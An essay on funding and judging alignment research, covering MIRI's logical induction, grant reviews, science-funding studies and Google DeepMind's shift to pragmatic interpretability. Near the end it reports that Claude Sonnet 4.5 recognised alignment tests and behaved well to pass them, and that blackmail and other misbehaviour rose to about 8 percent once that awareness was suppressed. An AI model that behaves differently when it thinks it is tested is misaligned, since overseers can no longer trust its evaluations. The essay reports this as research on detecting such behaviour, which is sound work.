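The outside reviewers never saw the fifth result, which MIRI published in September 2016 as its paper on logical induction. It combined the aims of the two papers that had disappointed the reviewers.

Ordinary probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Mathematics already determines whether a digit of π that nobody has calculated is a 5, so the theory requires a probability of 0 or 1, but a sensible person would say 10 percent. MIRI wanted rules for this sort of estimate. One of the earlier papers gave a method that followed logical relations, so that the probabilities of claims known to exclude one another never added up to more than 1. The other gave a method that learned from patterns, so that a late digit of π was as likely to be a 5 as a 3. According to Soares, the simple ways of achieving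 these two results were incompatible.

Logical induction replaces both methods with a market. A share in a claim pays one dollar if the claim turns out to be true, and its price serves as the claim's probability. Every computer program that runs reasonably fast is a trader. Every day a theorem-prover settles a few more claims, and the traders buy and sell. The prices count as a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

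Suppose the market keeps charging 30 cents for shares in "this digit is a 5" for successive digits of π. A trader who sells one share per digit collects 30 cents each time and pays out a dollar about one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents. If the trader waits for earlier bets to settle before placing more, it can keep profiting forever at limited risk. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some fast program can predict the digits better than chance. The same requirement makes prices logically consistent over time. If shares in a claim and in its negation cost 40 cents each, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and is certain to collect a dollar, so the sum of the two prices must approach a dollar.

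MIRI proved that such prices exist and that a computer can calculate them. Each day the algorithm adds traders to its list and finds prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing. The work was a success by Carnap's criteria for a better concept, because one short definition yields many properties that people had been trying to obtain one at a time.

Logical induction did not answer every objection to the earlier papers. The algorithm is far too slow to use, although Soares had said that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms and that the existing theories of ideal reasoning could not be computed at all. The guarantees also concern the long run and put almost no limits on the prices on a given day. An adviser had complained that under the earlier theory a system could be certain of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct itself given more computing time.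 A developer who wants to know whether a particular system is safe today would have the same complaint about logical induction.

### Dewey's 10 percent

In 2017 Dewey published his own assessment of the agenda. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for it and had settled for a simple one. The argument was that advanced AI will have an enormous effect on the world, and people may be unable to intervene once it is powerful enough. If its designers lack a satisfying account of how it should reason, the argument went, they will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic. Soares compared these mistakes to a decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security flaws decades later.

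Dewey agreed with much of this, but he gave the agenda only about a 20 percent chance of helping significantly if it reached maturity and little other alignment research was done. He lowered the figure to about 10 percent when he allowed for other research, in particular training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, which he thought was more promising.

He doubted that the agenda would apply to real systems. Theorists already had AIXI, a complete mathematical description of an ideal agent, and he knew of no case in which such a description had helped anyone predict or fix a fault in a working AI system. Few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the agenda, either. He thought MIRI's unusual style and distance from universities might have put them off, since he was fairly sure that philosophers had overlooked good work by MIRI on decision theory for such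 reasons. But AI researchers had taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, including how to build systems that accept correction, which would be surprising if MIRI's style had put them off the agenda.

This is a better argument than counting supporters because it compares two parts of one organisation's work. But researchers may have preferred the other topics because those topics were easier to connect to existing methods, whether or not they mattered more.

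Dewey also treated the optimism of MIRI's staff as evidence. He had talked with them for years, thought them careful, and said it would be a mistake to put the chance that they were closer to the truth as low as 1 percent. He favoured keeping the agenda at about its existing size, so that people would have a reasonable chance of finding out if it was more important than it looked.

### One enthusiastic review

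A few months later Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety. The funder had found nobody with comparable credentials and comparable enthusiasm for MIRI's research. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* adds that the $1.25 million a year was conditional on MIRI's raising an equal amount elsewhere.

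Most of the advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it had become more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". One well-qualified enthusiast is reasonable evidence for that claim, even if the average reviewer is unconvinced. A funder that required majority support would not have funded Faraday's work on lines of force.

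But the number of reviewers the funder asked also matters. On the invented figures above, a single impressed reviewer raises the chance of a real advance from 50 to 80 percent. If twelve equally good reviewers read the same work and exactly one is impressed, the chance falls to 38 percent, because a real advance should have impressed two or three of them. Open Philanthropy could answer that the 2017 reviewer was better placed than most and had read a stronger paper. Outsiders could not check this, because Open Philanthropy published neither the reviewer's name nor the review. One critic objected that such a large grant rested on one anonymous opinion of a paper that no journal had published. The critic wanted an open competition judged by a panel of experts. A panel would have made the decision easier to defend, but MIRI would probably have lost if the panel had voted like the 2016 reviewers.

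### Research that outsiders could not see

In 2017 MIRI started a new set of projects, which it announced in 2018 and kept mostly private. Its researchers were looking for new foundations for AI that would make it easier to align and would not depend on gradient descent.

In its update for 2020, MIRI reported limited progress on them. Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. They stopped partly because he thought the field was working to a deadline, which made slow progress a reason to try something else even if the theory might be sound.

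MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020, more than in any year covered by the reviews described here. It was also publishing less of the work it considered important, and it warned that its public papers were unrepresentative of its research. The researchers themselves concluded that the work had failed, and outsiders could neither check that conclusion nor learn much from it.

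In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, explained that the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and that politicians and the public had been more receptive to warnings than MIRI expected. MIRI continued some research, including on Agent Foundations.

### Does the outcome vindicate anyone?

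The sceptical reviewers of 2016 assessed a different project from the one that "largely failed", so that failure doesn't show they were right. The turn to policy doesn't show it either, because it had more to do with the speed of AI development than with any discovery about logical uncertainty.

The advisers' most specific forecast has held up so far. They said the agenda was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning within 20 years. Ten years later, the leading systems are neural networks, and developers do not rely on logical induction to train or check them. The advisers were right about the agenda's relevance if it is judged by practical help to date.

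The reviewers were less reliable at judging progress. Two of the papers looked minor to people who judged them separately, but combining their aims had already led MIRI to logical induction, a much better result. MIRI had not yet written up logical induction and had shown it only to Christiano and Dewey. Before the reviews, Soares had said that he considered the two papers a single result, and he gave a 70 percent chance that Christiano would regard them together as legitimate progress.

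Soares's strategic beliefs have a mixed record. His hope that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first has fared badly, since MIRI looked for different foundations and gave up while the rest of the field kept using gradient descent. We still don't know whether people can align very capable systems without a principled understanding of their reasoning. Dewey was right that training on human judgements would suit the systems people went on to build, but the growth of reward-seeking in o3 gives reason to doubt that such methods are enough. It is almost impossible to judge Dewey's 10 percent estimate from one outcome, because nine out of ten ideas with that chance should fail.

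The 2017 grant is harder to defend as a prediction. Open Philanthropy increased its support largely because of logical induction, but the money was general support for 2018 to 2020, when MIRI put most of its effort into the closed projects. Reviewers could have assessed the old results perfectly and still learned little about those projects. The funder was betting on the judgement of the people who would choose the next project.

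### Judging the output and judging the process

When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked in 2025 whether AI systems could safely take over alignment research, he drew a distinction that fits this case well. Someone can judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate by checking what it says, which he calls output-focused evaluation, or by looking at who wrote it and how, which he calls process-focused evaluation. Most readers of such a book have to rely mainly on the second method, though people usually mix the two.

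The 2016 paper reviews focused on output, while Dewey judged the process, giving weight to the care and track record of MIRI's staff. After 2018, outsiders had little other evidence. But careful and sincere people can spend years on a mistaken theory, so a good process is weak evidence that any one result is right. It is even weaker evidence when the researcher is an AI system. A funder can often tell that a human researcher is honestly trying to do good work, but a model may have learned to produce whatever its evaluator rewards.

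Carlsmith thinks output is hardest to check in what he calls conceptual research, where neither experiments nor formal proof helps much by the time someone has to judge the work. Developers who want a model to predict text better can measure their success with a single number. Biologists and physicists have to interpret their results, but they can settle many disputes with another experiment, and mathematicians can check one another's proofs. People judging conceptual research can only think and argue about it. As evidence that this works poorly, Carlsmith cites philosophy and futurism, where experts disagree far more persistently than natural scientists do. He counts much alignment theory as conceptual research, including attempts to understand agency and to make its concepts exact.

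Whether work belongs in this category depends on what checks are available, not on how deep the ideas are. Einstein's theory of relativity falls outside it because physicists could test its predictions. Research can also leave the category, as work on deception by AI systems partly did once researchers had models capable enough to test.

A reader objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual judgement too. The reader had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb their chemical messengers and found figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would only confirm both numbers. The reader thought one team had made a false assumption about what it was measuring, since a messenger can clear the gap between two cells before any cell has reabsorbed it. Carlsmith replied that others can test this explanation once somebody suggests it. The reader was not satisfied,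 because others can check a reviewer's claim that something is missing but not a claim that *nothing* is.

New theoretical frameworks often fail by leaving out something essential, so it is a serious problem for exploratory theory if reviewers can't detect omissions. MIRI's reviewers could check its theorems, but they had no comparable way to find out whether a theory of ideal reasoners leaves out whatever makes a trained network dangerous.

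Another reader pointed out that in natural science a few people with good judgement often see the answer early, and the others are persuaded as evidence accumulates, as geologists were about plate tectonics. Philosophers have no such evidence to persuade each other with, so bad ideas can survive, and the people who proposed them can hire others who share them. If this is right, the choice of reviewers matters most in fields where later evidence won't show that the choice was bad.

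### What a proof checker leaves open

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made publishable progress on roughly 9 percent of them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by the version of ChatGPT available to Pro subscribers.

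Many of the proofs were written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. If a proof passes, nobody has to trust the author or spend months looking for a gap. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete Lean proofs for 42 percent of the results. They also reported that OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14 others within days.

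Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose a program produces a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but its definition of "prime" accidentally includes every odd number. The proof will pass, since 8 is 1 + 7 and 10 is 1 + 9, but it will be worthless. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They thought there was little room for such a mistake in the most famous result, because its statement was only nine lines long and used a standard definition.

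That result concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, so the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10⁸⁰ that is about 10⁷⁰, a tiny fraction of the total. Before this, mathematicians could not rule out an error that grew almost as fast as x.

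Leech and colleagues note that this theorem has a formal proof, and separately rate its significance, originality, practical use and whether it enables further work. Lean can't help with any of those ratings. On originality, they cite one verdict that there was "nothing much" new, and also the mathematician Frank Calegari's remark that nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis. They rate its practical use as none. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, likewise knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results, but had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find many uses for them.

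Mathematicians nevertheless judged the importance of the best results within days. One says in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) that a human who had done this would have won an instant Fields Medal, the field's most famous prize. Roman Sauer, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognized one of his own favourite techniques in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. They could react so quickly because they already agreed on which problems mattered and knew what earlier attempts had lacked. MIRI's reviewers had no agreed list of important problems, and much of MIRI's work was an attempt to draw one up.

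Cheap proofs also make the difficulty of a result weaker evidence of a researcher's skill. In 2016 Beckstead wanted the outside reviewers to say how hard MIRI's results were to get, which was then a fair sign of skill. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each of OpenAI's results cost between $100 and $1,000 to produce. Anyone with access to such a model can add an impressive theorem to a proposal, so a reviewer's judgment now depends more on whether the researchers chose a definition worth proving things about.

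One outside reviewer of MIRI's paper on patterns found gaps in it, and a proof checker could have settled those doubts. It would not have helped with the other outside reviewer's concern that the whole setting was too general to be useful in practice.

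## What do studies of science funding show about asking for results early?

The best evidence that researchers do different work when a funder wants results soon comes from American biomedicine, where two large funders have supported similar scientists on very different terms. A single case like MIRI's cannot show whether wanting early results has this effect.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, mostly pays for projects. Applicants plan their experiments years ahead, and review panels like to see preliminary results. A typical grant comes up for renewal after three to five years, when scientists with few results may lose their funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private nonprofit, says it funds "people, not projects". It appoints scientists for about five years, lets them change direction, and funds them for two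 more years if it decides not to renew their appointment.

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way to alter a chosen gene in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop the third project. He spent nearly all his effort on it anyway, knowing he would probably lose his funding if he had no strong data by the deadline. Four years later the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice", and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. His case shows that a short deadline can force someone with an unusual idea to risk their funding to pursue it, though one success can't establish how often such advice is wrong.

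### Patience at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tells Capecchi's story before testing the general claim. It follows 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and compares them with 393 early-career prize winners who depended mainly on NIH funding.

The HHMI scientists had stronger records before their appointment, averaging 8.5 papers in the top 1 percent by citations, against 3.7 for the prize winners. Azoulay and his co-authors therefore dropped people who had no plausible counterpart in the other group, leaving 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists, and then compared how much each group's output changed.

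By this method, an HHMI appointment increased the number of papers by 39 percent and the number in the top 1 percent by 97 percent. The 97 percent figure is uncertain. Its standard error implies a 95 percent interval from about 23 to 215 percent, and a simpler before-and-after comparison without the weighting gives 44 percent. The HHMI scientists also published about 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before the appointment, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks. Their topics also changed more than the prize winners' did.

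For about three years after the appointments, the two groups' output was nearly the same, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only in the fourth or fifth year. A funder who wanted early results and compared the groups at year three would have concluded that HHMI's patient funding had no effect.

HHMI judged its scientists, but late. About 15 percent lost their appointments at the first review, and their publication record made little difference to who stayed. At the second review, 28 percent of the remainder lost theirs, and the record mattered a great deal. This fits a theory by Gustavo Manso, who co-wrote the study, that the best way to encourage exploration is to both tolerate early failure and reward long-term success.

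The study doesn't show how much of the effect came from patience. HHMI scientists also had generous budgets, detailed feedback from eminent colleagues and freedom to drop a failing project. They did not publish more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. Selection may also explain part of the difference, since HHMI's judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to do something bold.

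Some of the HHMI scientists still applied for NIH grants, and NIH panels gave their applications worse scores than the prize winners'. Azoulay and colleagues see this as a sign that NIH review discourages exploration, but they also mention that the HHMI scientists may have put less work into their applications because they already had secure funding.

### What reviewers' scores predict

Funders would have less need to wait for results if reviewers could reliably pick the best projects from written plans. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined 137,215 grants that the NIH had awarded between 1980 and 2008. Each application had received a percentile score, with 0 the best. They compared grants scored by the same panel in the same year and controlled for the applicants' past publications, grants and institutions. A score about ten points worse was associated with 15 percent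 fewer citations, 7 percent fewer papers and 14 percent fewer patents. The reviewers evidently learned something from the proposals that was not on the applicants' CVs.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, the score explained only about 1 percent of the variation in output. In random pairs of one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better score about 54 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17 percent produced no citations.

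The two analyses use the same data and hardly contradict each other. A weak tendency is easy to see when averaged over a hundred thousand grants, and it adds up to a lot of science, but it barely helps a funder choose between two good proposals. The scores do seem to be more informative at the very top. Li and Agha found that they predicted the rarest, most cited papers better than they predicted ordinary output, and Fang and colleagues found that grants scoring 2 or better earned significantly more citations than the rest.

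Neither analysis includes rejected applications, so reviewers may be much better at screening out bad proposals than at ranking good ones. Fang and colleagues say there is general agreement that reviewers can spot serious flaws. They suggest that panels only identify the best fifth of applications, and that the NIH choose among these at random or according to its priorities. Their plan is more limited than a lottery for all research money, because an application still has to convince reviewers that it is sound. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for one of its grant programmes.

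Li and Agha also found that funded grants with scores worse than 50 did better than their scores would suggest. These made up about 1 percent of funded grants, and were funded mostly because NIH staff overruled the panel. The group is small and unusual, but its results are some evidence for letting an informed programme officer back a few proposals that the panel disliked.

Reviewers who were this bad at telling good projects from weaker ones would lose money in the earlier example of staged funding. But the reviewers in that example see the results of a first stage, while NIH panels mostly see a plan.

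### How novel proposals fare

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. Scientists submitted 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease. The organisers recruited 142 accomplished researchers, some of whom worked on the disease, and randomly assigned each one 15 proposals to review. The reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals. They scored each one from 1 to 10 for its likely impact, which produced 2,130 scores.

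The reviewers disagreed widely. Which proposal they were reading explained only 26 percent of the variation in scores, and who was reading it explained 19 percent. Reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal also scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest away. Because the assignment was random, closeness itself must have caused this. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more of everything in a proposal, and that its faults are harder for an outsider to see than its promise. (Among MIRI's advisers the pattern was reversed, since the one who had thought longest about its questions was the most favourable.)

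A librarian described each proposal with standard medical keywords. The researchers measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if 11 of them are new, its novelty is one sixth. On a straight-line estimate, the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel, or about one standard deviation of all the scores.

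A straight line slightly misrepresents how scores changed with novelty. A modest amount of novelty raised scores, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. This estimate is also weaker than the one for closeness, because novelty can't be assigned at random. The researchers had to adjust for other features of the proposals, and they could do this for only 689 of the scores. They acknowledge that very novel ideas may be worse on average, in which case the reviewers were right to score them lower.

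Keywords are also a crude measure of novelty. A proposal to replace a confused concept with a better one might use the same keywords as the work it criticises, and the study would count it as conventional. So deconfusion work may fare better or worse than the proposals the study counted as novel.

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, point out that agencies usually rank proposals by their average score, although novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high marks. If four reviewers each give a safe proposal 7, it averages 7. A strange proposal that gets 10, 10, 4 and 3 averages 6.75 and loses, even though two reviewers scored it well above the safe one. Funders who want to support exploration could consider the highest scores as well as the average, as Open Philanthropy in effect did when it increased MIRI's funding after one enthusiastic review.

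Novel work that does get funded may still look unsuccessful for years. In 2017 Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan examined research articles published in 2001 across all fields. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, and scored it higher if those journals came from distant fields. Highly novel papers varied more than others in how often they were cited. They were more likely to be among the most cited 1 percent over the long run, but not in the first few years. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals, and their extra citations came mostly from other fields. A funder that counted citations within the field after three years would therefore undervalue them, even if it had no bias against novelty.

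### Hindsight and TRACES

People have argued since at least the 1960s about whether research without a stated use eventually proves useful. Two American agencies studied the question that decade and reached opposite conclusions.

Sherwin and Isenson's *Project Hindsight* examined what the Department of Defense had gained from its spending on research by comparing recent weapons with the ones they had replaced, which were 10 to 20 years older. The improvements came from many small innovations working together, and only about 10 percent of these had existed when the older weapon was designed. Teams of specialists traced 710 such innovations. About 9 percent were scientific and the rest technological, and only 0.3 percent, or about two, came from research with no practical aim.

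This alarmed people who depended on funding for basic research. The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of that research, commissioned a reply called TRACES, published in 1968. TRACES followed the history of five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and the videotape recorder, and found that about 70 percent of the key events were research with no practical aim.

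Much of the difference comes from how far back each study looked. Hindsight's teams concentrated on work done after the Second World War, about 20 years back, while TRACES went back 50 years or more. An innovation might depend on seven advances from undirected research done 25 to 40 years earlier and three from engineering done in the last 15 years. A study that looked back 20 years would find only the engineering, while one that looked back 50 years would find that 70 percent of the advances came from undirected research.

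Hindsight's comparison with older weapons had a similar effect, because it counted only knowledge that the new weapon used and the old one did not. Old and new radar sets both rely on Maxwell's equations, so the comparison left out his work, however essential it was.

A 2019 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine doubts that the 20-year window explains everything. In Hindsight's data, the number of important contributions fell sharply toward the 20-year limit, whereas one might expect it to rise if many more lay just beyond. This is a fair point about engineering, which made up nine tenths of the data. It is weaker for undirected research, which could have a separate peak too far back for the window to capture. The article also suggests that TRACES may have been right about the innovations of its own time, but that new basic science may have mattered less to engineering since.

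Each agency's study reached a conclusion that suited its budget. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine suggests that the political row over a 1966 preview may have changed what Hindsight's later reports said. Both studies also began with successes and worked backward, so whatever time window they used, they could not count the undirected research that led nowhere. A funder deciding what to support needs to know about that research too.

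### Can anyone name the use in advance?

A better design starts with the grants and traces what they led to. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) linked NIH grants to the papers they supported, and those papers to the drug and biotechnology patents that cited them.

They also needed to rule out the possibility that the NIH puts more money into fields that are about to produce patents anyway, so they used the cutoff in NIH scores. Suppose 20 applications in one research area fall just above or below the cutoff. If chance decided which side they landed on, about ten would get funded. If 13 do, the area has received a little extra money for reasons that have little to do with its promise. By comparing areas that got more and less of this extra money, they estimated that an additional $10 million led to 2.7 more patents by private firms,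 or about one patent for every two or three grants.

Half of the patents that resulted from NIH funding were for a different disease from the one the money was meant for. An evaluator who counted only patents for the intended disease would therefore miss about half of them. The official purpose of a grant is a poor guide to where its results will be useful, though scientists may have foreseen the other uses. For example, a scientist may apply to the cancer institute while knowing that the work bears on diabetes.

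Whether a grant is aimed at a disease is also a poor guide to whether it will lead to patents. *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017), an MIT news release, reports figures from a related analysis in which about 35 percent of the grants aimed at a disease led to patents, compared with 30 percent of the others. A funder that supported only grants aimed at a disease would have slightly raised its success rate and given up nearly all the benefit of the others.

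These findings count against insisting on one named application. They are weaker evidence against asking for some account of how the work could be useful, because all these grants came from a health agency. Biomedicine also has thousands of firms looking for results to use, while far fewer people are waiting to apply a new concept in alignment theory.

### How much of this applies to alignment?

The biggest difference between funding biology and funding alignment is how soon the results are needed. A patient funder of biology loses little if a discovery becomes useful in 30 years instead of 10. Some alignment researchers think the systems they worry about will arrive much sooner, and for a funder who agrees with them, Hindsight's short window is the right one. Research that would have become useful in 2050 has no value to this funder if the dangerous decisions come in 2032. In the HHMI study,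 the extra successes began only in the fourth or fifth year, and those were papers, which developers would still have had to read and apply.

But the time results take in biology may be a poor guide to how long they take in alignment theory. Capecchi needed four years to show that his method could work, while someone with an idea about learning dynamics can often train a small network in an afternoon. Reviewing work on learning dynamics after three years may therefore be less premature than reviewing mouse genetics after three years. For research on what it means to have a goal, where there may be no experiment to run, the comparison with biology is more likely to underestimate how long results take.

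There are also too few qualified reviewers. For Boudreau and colleagues' competition, a medical school could recruit 142 experts from its own staff, but probably fewer than 142 people in the world could competently review a proposal on the foundations of agency. Having fewer reviewers makes the average score less reliable. Scores in the competition varied with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, even after accounting for differences in proposal quality and reviewer harshness. An average over 14 reviewers, as in the competition, has an error of about 0.45 points. With three reviewers, roughly the number who read each of MIRI's papers, the error is about 1 point, as large as the whole gap in scores between the closest and most distant reviewers.

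All these studies measure success by papers, citations or patents. These measures are imperfect in medicine, but a drug patent has some connection to treating a disease. Alignment has no comparable measure, and even a confused concept can attract thousands of citations. If alignment theorists funded on HHMI's terms doubled their output of highly cited papers, the funder still would not know whether anyone was better able to make an AI system safe.

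The HHMI result may also depend on whom HHMI chose. Its scientists had already run their own laboratories and produced important work, and each university could nominate only a few people. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the effect may not extend to less talented scientists, and that HHMI's feedback might get worse if the programme grew. Many people who apply to do exploratory alignment research are early in their careers and have no comparable record, so a funder can't tell in advance which of them would use five years of freedom well.

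## When does asking for a path to impact help, and when does it harm?

Researchers can also demand a path to impact from their own work. In December 2025, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had done so and had given up its main goal, a nearly complete account of how a neural network computes its answers. The team now picks problems that it thinks people must solve before very capable AI arrives, and it urges other researchers to do the same.

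The post recommends that a project have a "North Star" and a proxy task. The North Star is an intermediate goal that would make AI safer if reached, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they notice a test. The proxy task is something researchers can measure on current models, such as suppressing that behaviour in one model that shows it. A proxy task is good if success on it would make the researchers believe they were closer to the North Star.

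The team gave several reasons for the change. Models had begun to show behaviour that safety researchers had only imagined, so there was more to study. Progress toward a complete account had been disappointing, and most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that reason at length. The team also wanted its work to be useful within about ten years. It claimed only that one more researcher would probably do more good by working on practical tasks, not that the ambitious goal was worthless.

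### What the team learned from sparse autoencoders

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that case studies influenced his thinking a lot. The most detailed case study in the post is about sparse autoencoders, a tool the team spent much of 2024 on.

At each layer, a language model represents a piece of text as a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The model seems to use more concepts than the list has numbers, so each number takes part in many concepts and means little by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the concepts. It rewrites the list x as a sum

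x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction that may stand for a concept, and each f is zero or a positive number that gives the strength of that "feature" in this piece of text. There can be many more features than numbers in x, but training pushes most of them to zero. In a common version, it minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using features. Suppose x has only two numbers, and three directions of equal length, d₁, d₂ and d₃, are spread evenly around a circle. They add up to zero, so 2d₁ and 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃ are equal. The penalty is 2λ for the first sum and 5λ for the second, so training favors the description with a single feature.

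The team hoped that this method would give a readable description of any activity inside a network. It measured progress by the error for a given number of active features, and found designs that reduced it. But the team could not say how small the error had to be, or what anyone could do with a smaller one. In the six months after the 2023 paper that popularized the method, the team felt it had learned little about whether its hope was realistic.

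This measure can mislead badly, as the earlier example of a network that stores each animal's leg length and tail length shows. A sparse autoencoder with one feature per species can reproduce both lengths exactly with one active feature at a time. A sparse autoencoder with one feature per length also reproduces them exactly, but needs two active features. The first therefore scores better on this measure, even though the network stores lengths, not species.

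The team learned more when it gave the tool practical jobs. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. Results were also poor when researchers used the features to make a model forget something. But the tool was good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that respond to people and places the model knows facts about. The team lowered the method's priority, and doubts it could have made that decision with any confidence from reconstruction scores.

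Simple methods often did as well or better. One is the probe, a basic classifier trained on a network's internal activity. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that probes are "really boring" but effective. But practical tests do not settle every dispute. The Stanford page *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a paper whose title says that simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders at steering models, and a reply whose title says that sparse autoencoders can outperform the baselines.

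This case is good evidence for testing ideas on tasks, but weaker evidence for demanding a path to impact, because the work on sparse autoencoders already had one. A funder who asked for a theory of change in early 2024 would have received the plausible answer that many safety problems would become easier if researchers could read any activity in a network. The project lacked a test of the first step in that argument. Much of the dispute over the post becomes clearer once we separate these two demands, since a path to impact requires a use for the work, while a test requires only a result that could have come out differently.

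### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The post's other main example is Anthropic's alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0 percent. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a steering vector to reduce a model's awareness that it was being tested. Researchers can make such a vector by giving a model two contrasting prompts, such as one that suggests a test and one that suggests real use. They record the model's internal activity for each prompt as a list of numbers and subtract one list from the other. The result is a direction that roughly represents "this is a test", which they can subtract from the model's activity while it works. With this direction suppressed,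 the model misbehaved in roughly 8 percent of cases. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

Researchers can't assume that the 8 percent is the model's true rate of misbehaviour. Google DeepMind notes that a vector of this kind might also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would cause the behaviour that researchers thought they were uncovering. The team doubts that this happened here. Either way, the experiment showed that researchers couldn't rely on the 0 percent, which is useful to know before releasing a model.

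The post rightly presents this as a success for practical research. But according to Lindsey's account there, the project began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. The model then resorted to blackmail more often in a test. Lindsey's team did not choose a higher rate of blackmail as its target. Doing so would have ruined the experiment, because many ways of making a model behave badly reveal nothing about its awareness of tests.

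Another project that Lindsey supervised started from the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot presents to its users. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a definite goal and eventually found one main direction in the model's activity that seemed to correspond to the character. They asked only afterward whether holding the model to that direction would make it harder to manipulate. The post concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if they had started by looking for a proxy task.

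### Two weeks of curiosity

Google DeepMind does allow projects that start from curiosity. It advises researchers to choose a setting where useful findings are likely, such as deception by real models or the reasoning of models trained to think at length, and to set a time limit for free exploration in advance. The team itself aims for two weeks. Researchers should then look for an objective test of what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they may extend the period once, and after that they should move on.

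The test of an insight can be a simple prediction that a certain change will have a certain effect, and researchers may think of it after the insight. One project compared a model trained to reason with its base model. The two mostly predicted the same next word, but differed sharply at the start of some sentences, including those that began with "Wait". If someone supplied the "Wait", the base model was fairly good at going back over its own work. The researchers guessed that training had taught the model when to reconsider more than how. To test this, they let the base model write while the trained model only signalled when to go back, and the combination recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance.

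Nobody had to say how that result would make AI safer, so the advice for exploratory projects is closer to asking for a test than a path to impact. Much of the work on learning dynamics could provide such a test. The team is more restrictive about settings. It does not count toy models or very small language models as useful settings, and it holds projects that use them to a higher standard. That would make it harder to justify the work on linear networks that explains why networks learn strong patterns first.

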